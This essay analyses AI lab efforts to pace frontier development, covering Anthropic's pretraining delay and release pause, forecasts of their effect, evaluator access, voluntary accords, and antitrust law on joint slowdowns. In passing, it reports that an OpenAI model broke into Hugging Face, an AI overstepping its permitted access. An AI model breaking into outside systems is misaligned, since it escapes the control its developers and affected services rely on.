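Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, calling on labs to improve their models more slowly, though he specified that this did not mean halting training. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk quickly backed the call and that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, did so more cautiously. Anthropic then launched three frontier models in the 79 days before Amodei's next essay on the subject, or one every 26 days,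 its usual rate.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced more specific steps, which he describes as the first towards following the rules he wants legislators to pass.

| Step | When it ends | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining of the next model from November | January, or later if safety and security still fall short | Staff and outside evaluators with access |
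| Pause general release of new frontier models | When Anthropic's filters against misuse are good enough | Anyone can see a launch, but only insiders can judge the filters |
| Wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research | After 14 days | Staff and outside evaluators with access |

Anthropic also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The 14-day wait is an experiment, so Anthropic could end it without breaking a promise.

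The six-week delay is easy to confuse with the release pause, which has no end date. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treats the six weeks as a delay to a public release, but they apply to pretraining. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) points out that the delay does not affect the models customers can already use.

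Only the release pause directly affects the interval between public models, and it had not made much difference by early December. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It had gone 42 days between launches twice earlier in the year, so the current gap would be unusual only if it lasted past 21 December. The gap would have to last past 21 January to exceed the 73 days between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

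The pretraining delay could postpone a later release by about six weeks if that release needs the new base model. But by November Anthropic had an unreleased model with a better base than Fable 5.2's. Once it lifts the release pause, Anthropic could post-train and release models like that one before the new base model is ready.

That model's existence also gives some support to a suspicion raised in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that using the announcement as cover to keep racing would be egregious and that someone inside would report it.

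Anthropic is making some sacrifices that would be hard to explain as a normal gap between training runs. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Outside evaluators could settle the question about pretraining by publishing what Anthropic had planned for November before it decided to wait.

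### Why six weeks may amount to three days

Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project disagree with him about its effect on capabilities. In their model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

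The effect is so small because Anthropic continues its research while it waits. Staff can keep finding better training methods, improving existing models and running experiments with them. When pretraining starts in January, it can use six more weeks of discoveries. If methods improve sixfold a year, the same computing power is then about 23% more effective than it would have been in November, so the run makes up part of the lost time.

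The lab does lose the extra help it would have had from the new model. If that model would make research 5% faster, a lab that gets it six weeks later loses 42 × 0.05 = 2.1 days of research at the old speed. This simplified calculation is not the forecasters' own, but it gives a result of about the same size.

The same reasoning explains why a 14-day wait for every new model can matter more than a single 42-day delay. The lab loses time with each model, and loses more as models contribute more to research. If a model would make research 50% faster, a lab that waits two weeks to use it would lose seven days of work. Lifland estimates that keeping the 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

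In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would delay the arrival of superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's. Both results depend on guesses about how much AI will speed up research. But if the figures are even roughly right, these waits would provide a small fraction of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for.

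A delay can be worthwhile even if it barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. Six weeks of security work before training protect the new model from its first day, since nobody can steal weights that do not exist yet. The forecast also covers only the delay, and not the effects of moving over 100 people away from building models. That move could slow capabilities progress more than the delay does, and it could speed up safety research.

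However, if the low estimate is right and the delay sets Anthropic back by only a few days of progress, its case is weaker evidence that a lab can wait when waiting would set it back much further.

### How investors and rivals responded

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Hendricks and Singhal found that companies that miss product deadlines lose value on average, so a fall would have been less surprising. Investors may have thought the delay small, or welcomed a lower risk of accidents. They may also have been reacting to weekend rumors that Anthropic's AI had found ways to defeat encryption. One day's share price isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it doesn't support the idea that shareholders always punish caution.

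By 5 December, rivals had had only five days to respond. Labs usually leave weeks between launches, and a change to a training schedule may not be visible for months. It will take until early 2027 to see whether OpenAI and Google slow down, keep to their plans or launch more while Anthropic waits.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that every developer agree on limits to how capable their models can become, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One measure of capability would be perplexity, which is calculated from pretraining loss.

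Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version of this limit, in which labs train no model with lower perplexity for the next few months. They think it would help, but less than other ways of slowing down, partly because labs could game it. They suggest that a lab could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text worse than its other abilities suggest.

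Pachocki names other problems, including that labs are hard to compare and that progress also comes from outside pretraining. A limit set at GPT-4o's perplexity, for example, would have blocked almost none of OpenAI's progress from that model to o3.

### How a norm spreads

No contract between labs requires them to publish safety documents at launch, and the late or missing documents of 2025 had few obvious consequences. A norm like this depends on people outside the lab's management being willing to act. Customers can refuse to use a model that has no published assessment, and researchers can work elsewhere.

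Amodei thinks the job market is especially effective. When candidates accept an offer from Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best for a leading lab.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but sees two problems. Candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it. And a lab that stays ahead to set an example also pushes others to move faster, an effect Amodei himself acknowledges. A good norm on documents could therefore come with shorter intervals between models, leaving outsiders less time to read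 the documents.

Access for outside evaluators has spread quickly. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them employee-like access, so they could report incidents and verify that the company kept its promises. Anthropic named six METR staff for this role in October. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups, each working within an agreed scope. Both companies can redact some information, and OpenAI can also request delays to publication.

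Two months is fast for a practice that gives outsiders a view of a company's most valuable secrets. Anthropic's example may have helped, but OpenAI was also under pressure after its model broke into Hugging Face, and the US government was asking for more outside scrutiny. Outside evaluators also cost a lab far less than a long delay would, so a norm of using them can spread even among labs that have no intention of slowing down.

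Evaluators help labs slow down mainly by making other promises easier to check. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator could tell rivals about a lab's unreleased models. It could also confirm that the lab had not started a new training run, provided the lab could not redact the answer.

### The July letter and the White House Accord

On 28 July 2026, lab employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Over 1,100 people have signed it. According to DW11 (2026), in *DW11's Shortform*, the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders, but no chief executives.

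The employees asked for the means to slow down later, whereas the 2023 signatories had asked labs to stop immediately. This made the employees' letter much easier to sign, and it committed no lab to anything. OpenAI shared the letter and said that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", but did not say how anyone would recognize that point. Mowshowitz defends the modest request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, arguing that without preparation, labs and governments will be unable to coordinate when they need to, or will have to use much worse methods.

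On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

The Accord has clear dates, and outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor. But it doesn't limit how fast labs develop models or how often they release them. Auditors might lengthen the interval if labs had to wait for their approval, but hiring auditors doesn't by itself give them the power to stop a launch.

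### Whom the promises serve

Critics say labs make promises like these mainly for their own benefit. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but argues that a company's interests and its moral concerns cannot be aligned. Karpf wrote in September that Amodei was very worried, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut. The debut went ahead on 19 November and raised a record $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

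Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish a critical report, but it can't fine Anthropic or stop a training run. This is a strong objection to relying on evaluators alone, but a weaker one to having them at all, since a regulator would also need somebody inside the lab to find out what was happening.

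Anthropic's critics include people who share its concerns. Days before the company went public, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety said that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Lifland and the AI Futures Project welcome the November steps but think that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any lead the United States has over China. They want labs to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

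One defense of doing less is that stopping alone could make things worse. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, gives an example in which AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic stopped, it would then lower the chance of a good outcome unless the rival stopped too. The arithmetic is right, but any lab that considers itself the most careful can make the same argument, so all of them may keep going even though each would prefer a joint slowdown. Amodei wants governments to help labs coordinate, partly because competition law restricts what they can agree on by themselves.

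The other defense is that a lab's example shows rivals and legislators what is feasible. The timing suits that purpose. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Amodei proposes legislation in his essay that includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. One of StanislavKrym's commenters found it suspicious that the six-week delay would end around the time the new Congress convened.

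Even if Anthropic's promise serves its own interests, the 14-day wait could show how much research slows when staff have to use an older model, how often they ask for exceptions, and whether two weeks of testing find problems that would otherwise have been missed. If Anthropic lets its evaluators publish those results, legislators will have evidence about a rule that no lab has tried. Otherwise they will have only the company's word that it waited and that waiting helped.

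## Agreements among labs and competition law

If labs agreed to slow down, none of them would have to do it alone. But this would be a horizontal agreement, meaning one between competitors, and it might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" that restrains trade.

Customers can sue under the Act, as can federal and state officials. Customers who win collect treble damages, or three times what they lost. If a joint slowdown made a subscription worth $1 less a month to each of ten million subscribers, they would lose $120 million in a year, and the damages would be $360 million. The plaintiffs can collect the full amount from any one of the labs, which can't make the others pay a share.

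The argument that a joint slowdown is illegal has four premises:

1. The labs have made an agreement.
2. The agreement limits output or innovation.
3. Courts condemn such limits, either outright or after weighing their effects.
4. Safety is no defense.

### When similar behavior counts as an agreement

Competitors often do the same thing without agreeing to. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. They mostly described parallel behavior, but also quoted an executive who had told a newspaper that competing in a rival's territory might make "a quick dollar" but wouldn't be right. The Supreme Court threw the case out because plaintiffs need facts that suggest an actual agreement, and each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory.

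A lab may therefore delay a release because it has seen a rival delay one. Labs could in principle adopt the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each slows down as long as the other does, without communicating. In practice, they would probably have to discuss how to check each other's internal models, and those discussions could become evidence of an agreement.

Courts have also found agreements without proof that the competitors had talked to each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two Texas cinema chains sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on rival cinemas. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement, partly because a distributor that acted alone would have lost business. Labs often say they would lose business if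 they slowed down alone, so if several slowed at once after a public invitation, a court might conclude that each was relying on the others.

Executives' public remarks can also help prove an agreement. In 2016 a federal judge allowed passengers to go ahead with a lawsuit that accused four US airlines of agreeing to limit the number of seats. The passengers relied partly on executives' public comments about "capacity discipline". The Federal Trade Commission can also act against an invitation to collude that nobody accepts. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to set out terms for ending a price war.

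*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses an essay in which Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A conditional offer like this is riskier under antitrust law than a promise to slow down regardless of what rivals do, because a rival can accept it.

### Release dates, research limits and product standards

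If four labs agree not to release a new model before March, customers can't buy a better one until then, even if a lab has it ready in January. If the labs instead agree to do less research, each can still choose its own release dates, but all of them will have less to release. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) counts limits on the production, development or availability of a product as output restrictions, a definition that covers both agreements.

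The labs could reply that a serious accident could shut the industry down, so a short delay might raise output in the long run. They would then need evidence that the accident was likely and that the delay would help prevent it. They could also reply that they would still sell as much access to their existing models as before, but this argument is weaker because customers would be paying for something worse than they would otherwise have had.

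An agreement on product standards need not limit output. Suppose the labs adopt a common test of safeguards against hacking, and each releases a model only after the model passes. One lab's model passes in three weeks and another's in eight. Both labs may take longer than they would have without the test, but they still compete to pass first and to do better than the test requires. US courts usually weigh the effects of such standards instead of condemning them outright.

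Standards can also keep competitors out. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the companies. The leading labs could similarly write a safety test that only they could afford to run.

A standard that requires a minimum wait is harder to defend than one that requires a test result. A 60-day wait has a technical basis if testers can show that their work takes that long, but it looks like a disguised limit on output if the labs chose it to suit their release schedules.

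### The two legal tests

US courts use two main tests to judge agreements between companies. Under the per se rule, they condemn a type of agreement outright, whatever the reasons for it. They usually apply this rule to agreements that fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. Under the rule of reason, they weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled against the NCAA's cap on televised college football games. Lawyers often quote the opinion's statement that courts ordinarily condemn output limits outright, but the Court judged this cap under the rule of reason because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things.

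Felstead notes that courts may also avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a kind of arrangement. No court has ruled on a safety pause agreed between AI labs, so the labs could reasonably ask for the rule of reason. Their opponents would answer that such a pause is a familiar arrangement applied to a new product, since companies have been agreeing to hold back products for as long as antitrust law has existed.

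Under the rule of reason, the plaintiffs must first show that the agreement harms competition in some market. The labs can then point to benefits for competition, and the plaintiffs can answer that a less restrictive agreement would achieve the same benefits.

How a court defines the market could matter a great deal. On Vercel's gateway, models with published weights have a much larger share of tokens than of spending. The leading closed labs would therefore appear to face plenty of competition if the court measured the market in tokens, but they would look dominant if it measured spending or considered only the most capable models. An agreement has to include most of the leading developers to slow the frontier, but including more of them reduces competition further.

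### Safety as a defense

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It accepted that bad engineering could be dangerous but refused to consider whether competition itself was the problem. The Court said that exceptions for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute", since cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also kill people.

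This is a serious problem for the labs, because the usual argument for a joint slowdown is that competition makes them careless. The Supreme Court took a similar position in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), when a college sports body asked for special treatment because of its social goals and the Court told it to ask Congress instead.

One way the labs could try to distinguish their case is to present safety as a matter of product quality. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, so a common test would help them choose. But this argument supports shared testing much better than it supports a pause.

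The labs could also keep the agreement narrow by applying a pause only to models that fail a particular test and ending it when the fault is fixed. The engineers, by contrast, had banned bidding on every project, simple or complex.

Finally, the labs could argue that AI is different in kind. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. Those are strong reasons for a government to act, but a court applying the rule of reason looks for benefits to competition, and protecting bystanders is hard to describe as such a benefit.

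Under current law, there is a strong argument that a binding agreement between leading labs not to release or train models would be illegal. The argument is much weaker for an agreement to use common tests, and it fails if each lab decides separately to wait.

### Carmakers that delayed cleaner technology

Regulators have twice pursued carmakers for jointly holding back technology. In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 they had conspired not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. They had shared their patents without charge and agreed to introduce new devices at the same time, so no company could gain by being first.

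According to the department, the carmakers had also tried to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 model year. In 1964 the state approved devices made by other companies, and the carmakers then found that they could fit their own to 1966 models. In a 1969 settlement, they admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop cooperating in this way and to license their existing patents for free. Because they settled, no court decided whether the agreement among the carmakers had been illegal.

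The patent sharing is directly relevant to AI. It removed the reward for being first, much as publishing research immediately does in Gan's model, and the Justice Department treated it as part of the conspiracy.

The European Commission's case concerned diesel cars, which can clean their exhaust with a fluid called AdBlue. A car with a larger tank can use more of it between refills. From 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group discussed tank sizes, refill distances and average AdBlue use. The Commission found that they had agreed not to compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. In July 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

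This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development, with no price fixing or division of markets, so the Commission reduced the fines by 20%. It did not object to some of the companies' other cooperation, such as agreeing on a standard filler neck for the tank.

| | Carmakers | Labs in a safety slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| What they hold back | Cleaner exhaust | More capable models |
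| Effect on buyers | Worse cars | Worse models for a time |
| Effect on other people | More pollution | Less risk, but later benefits |
| What members gain | Nobody has to spend more to keep up | Nobody loses customers by waiting |

Unlike the carmakers, who held back a safeguard, the labs would hold back the product that creates the danger. This is a large moral difference, but it may matter less in a US court because buyers get a worse product in both cases.

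A safety agreement could also end up like the carmakers' agreement. If labs agree on 60 days of testing before each release, a lab that would have tested for 90 can stop at 60 and say it met the industry standard. To avoid this, the agreement should set only a minimum, and each lab should remain free to test longer or add stronger safeguards.

EU law has a clearer way to excuse a beneficial agreement. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that limit production or technical development. But Article 101(3) exempts an agreement if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place.

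In a decision published in 2000, the Commission exempted an agreement by washing machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models. It counted the environmental benefits to society, which it estimated at more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. Labs could similarly argue that a pause would benefit society by preventing accidents. But the washing machine makers still competed on price and features, whereas a pause by every leading lab might leave too little competition in developing better models. The labs would also have to judge for themselves whether they met the conditions for an exemption, and could be fined up to 10% of worldwide revenue if they were wrong.

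### Coordinated pausing

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for labs to pause together. Testers check each frontier model for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models and withholds related research. The other labs learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models. The labs resume work after researchers have studied the dangerous ability and the developers have met safety thresholds.

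Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. The table gives Felstead's view of the antitrust risk in each.

| Version | Why labs pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | The labs have a contract with each other | High, with a risk of per se treatment |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab has a separate contract with the same auditor | Lower than for a pausing agreement, but still real |
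| Pausing requirement | The law obliges them to | None from obeying the law |

Suppose one lab's model fails the tests and takes ten weeks to fix, while a second lab could release a similar model in two weeks. Under a pausing agreement, the second lab's customers would wait eight more weeks because of a fault in the first lab's model. The delay may be sensible if both models have the same dangerous ability, but a plaintiff would call it an output restriction.

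A pausing agreement works best if it has clear commitments, a duty to notify the other labs, outside checks and penalties for breaking it. Felstead points out that the same features would help prove that an illegal agreement existed. Labs that wrote a vaguer agreement would be safer in court, but they would have less reason to trust each other.

Labs could still face antitrust liability if each signed a separate contract with an auditor. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's case against the retailer Toys "R" Us, which had made separate deals with toy manufacturers to limit sales to its discount rivals. Each manufacturer agreed on condition that its competitors did too, so the FTC could treat the deals as one horizontal agreement among the manufacturers. A court might take the same view of labs that each promise an auditor to pause when any of them fails a test.

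METR already has access to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could become this kind of auditor. It would have to be careful about what it told each lab. Felstead lists planned release dates among the commercially sensitive facts that competitors should not exchange, and a lab that learned a rival's unreleased model had failed a test could infer something about when the rival can launch.

The labs could lower the legal risk if each promised the auditor to pause only when its own model fails. The auditor would publish every failure, and the other labs would decide separately what to do. A lab that paused would have no guarantee that its rivals would wait. But each lab would get information it currently lacks, and public pressure might persuade some rivals to wait.

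### The dispute of September 2026

In the second step of Amodei's September plan for slowing AI, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support. He wanted the government to mediate, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

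Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly backed the essay on 12 September, the day it appeared, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). On 14 September, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

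On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly and that this makes paid subscriptions worth less. They want to represent subscribers nationwide, and they ask for treble damages and a court order against the agreement. By early December, news outlets had reported no ruling.

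According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' own statements, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They describe the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. They do not claim that the companies invented their safety concerns.

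Lehane's remark is probably their most useful evidence because it shows contact between the companies, and *Twombly* requires more than similar behavior. But it does not show what the companies were working on. They may have been comparing safety tests, which would be much easier to defend than a joint slowdown.

The plaintiffs' main weakness is that the supposed agreement has no clear terms. Amodei's essay did not say how much slower each company should go, and a rival can praise the essay without promising to follow it. *Interstate Circuit* helps the plaintiffs because the distributors in that case didn't sign anything either. But those distributors had received specific demands, and the evidence showed that they largely complied.

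To win damages, the plaintiffs would also have to show that they had lost something. Anthropic kept releasing models at its usual rate after the essay, and the other companies kept releasing them too. The plaintiffs could argue that the companies would otherwise have released models even faster, but that is hard to prove. They have a better chance of getting an injunction, which requires only a threatened loss.

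If a judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs could demand the companies' internal documents. These might include planned launch dates from before and after 12 September, which would be the best evidence yet of whether labs change their schedules in response to each other.

Even if the case fails, it may make labs more cautious. Felstead argues that a lab's lawyers have to consider years of litigation and further lawsuits from customers and states, whether or not the lab would win.

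The labs can still lobby together. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961), US courts have generally protected companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies seeking regulation or an antitrust exemption.

The Trump administration objected. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". In October, the administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's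 *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

### Whether a slowdown would be a cartel

Critics of an exemption fear that labs would use safety as an excuse to stop competing. Suppose two labs each have $40 billion a year in revenue and spend $20 billion on research, mainly to keep up with each other. If both cut research by half, neither loses customers to the other and each keeps another $10 billion a year, while customers pay the same prices for slower progress. The deal is profitable even if the danger doesn't exist, so a lab's willingness to join doesn't prove it is worried about safety.

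Ferguson added that the companies were asking for "barriers to entry" that would protect them from new competitors. A new lab would have to meet the regulations, while the established labs would be allowed to cooperate. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Amodei helps the critics' case when he presents coordination in his essay as a way to gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

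The labs reply that they want the government involved. They have said so in public, whereas cartels normally hide from the authorities. Amodei asked for permission to hold certain safety conversations, and he wants outside evaluators to check what each company does. Altman said OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with the same safety requirements for everyone.

That reply is a better answer to the charge of secrecy than to the charge of self-interest. The companies may also have asked for more than Amodei did in his essay. Law360 reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond permission to talk.

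The terms of an agreement matter more than the labs' motives. An agreement is less likely to work as a cartel if each lab sets its own prices, an independent tester decides when a pause begins and ends, and new competitors can join on the same terms. Labs could also commit the money they save to safety research, which would remove much of the profit in the example above. If the labs refused terms like these, the critics' case would be much stronger.

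### Lawful routes

The antitrust lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. The routes below protect different things.

| Route | What it protects | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Tells labs whether the Justice Department now intends to sue over a specific plan | Customers and states can still sue, and the department can change its mind |
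| Agency guidance | Shows how federal agencies will judge a kind of cooperation | Does not bind courts, customers or states |
| Standards body | Gives the body itself the rule of reason and, after notice to the agencies, ordinary damages | Does not give member labs the same protection |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Gives joint research and testing the same two protections | Excludes most agreements to hold back a product |
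| Defense Production Act agreement | Gives labs a defense against federal and state antitrust claims | Needs the president's support and close official supervision |
| New statutory exemption | Whatever Congress decides to protect | Congress has to pass it |

A lab can request a business review letter by describing a plan to the Justice Department, which may reply that it doesn't currently intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it won't say. Officials can answer quickly if they want to. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department and the FTC promised answers on pandemic-related projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. A letter would be useful for a detailed plan, such as a shared auditor, but it would not have prevented a lawsuit like *Buist*.

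**Agency guidance.** In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones" for agreements unlikely to do harm, such as those between companies with no more than 20% of a market, or joint research where at least three other independent efforts could take its place. These zones would have done little to help with a slowdown, because an agreement small enough to qualify would leave out the rivals whose restraint the labs need.

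In February 2026 the agencies asked the public whether to issue new guidelines. *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (Abbott, 2026), a reply by a former general counsel of the FTC, recommends protecting joint safety tests, common standards and shared ways to prevent misuse. It would not protect "naked" agreements on output, meaning those that serve no wider joint project. Ferguson is suspicious of exemptions but might support some guidance. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines.

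A standards body that writes common tests can reduce the risk of another *Allied Tube* by letting small labs, customers and independent experts take part, and by hearing appeals. It should also base its requirements on evidence and let each lab choose its own release date. The tests could lengthen release intervals if they take time, but the labs could not use the body to agree on a longer interval for its own sake.

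The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to use the rule of reason when they judge a contract for joint research. Labs that notify the government in advance also pay only the actual loss if they are found liable, which would be $120 million instead of $360 million in the earlier example. The law covers much of what labs need for shared testing, including experiments and the exchange of research results, but it excludes agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their products. Felstead suggests that Congress add an exception for pauses that have a specific safety trigger, a time limit and outside review.

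The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies when there may be a direct threat to national defense. The attorney general has to find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, and officials supervise the meetings. In 2020 the government used the law to let medical suppliers coordinate to get supplies to people faster during the pandemic. An agreement to delay a product would therefore be an unusual use of the law. It would also need the support of an administration that has mocked the idea.

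The labs would need formal approval, because an official's informal approval can't protect them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that government employees had known about and tacitly approved their plan to prop up prices. The Supreme Court ruled that this gave them no immunity.

**A statutory exemption.** Congress has already exempted companies from antitrust law when they share information about cybersecurity threats. The Law Reform Institute took a similar approach in drafting a 2025 bill on frontier models, which Felstead supports. The bill would let companies exchange "information or assistance" to investigate or reduce a serious risk, but the federal agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. This wording clearly covers a warning about a dangerous model. A promise not to release one may not count as "assistance", so labs that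 wanted to pause together would need more explicit wording.

Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Congress had not enacted any exemption when the subscribers filed *Buist* in September.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose an exemption but would welcome guidance or business review letters. One points to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thinks governments should regulate AI directly, because the major developers have shown they can't be relied on to protect the public.

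The experts' preferred routes would help labs share tests, report incidents and check each other's safety claims, but would not reliably protect labs from competition law if they agreed to wait before releasing or training a model. For that, the labs would need an agreement under the Defense Production Act, a new exemption, or a law that made all of them wait.

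## Waiting periods and other rules set by governments

A government can make every lab wait before each release without changing how often releases come. Suppose a lab finishes a model every 45 days and an official review takes 60 days. For the table, also suppose that the lab's models improve by 14 points a year at full speed.

| During a review | Days between releases | Points gained per year |
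|---|---|---|
| Development continues and reviews can overlap | 45 | 14 |
| Development continues, but the reviewer takes one model at a time | 60 | 14 |
| Work on the next model stops | 105 | 6 |

If reviews overlap, customers get every model two months late, but the interval between releases doesn't change. If the reviewer takes one model at a time, the second model waits 15 days for its review to start, the third waits 30, and so on. The lab would probably start skipping models and submitting only its newest, so each release would be a bigger step. Development slows only in the last row, where the lab spends 60 of every 105 days waiting.

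### Rules in force

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked officials to design a voluntary review of the most capable models. Labs can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their hacking ability. The administration had earlier considered 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*.

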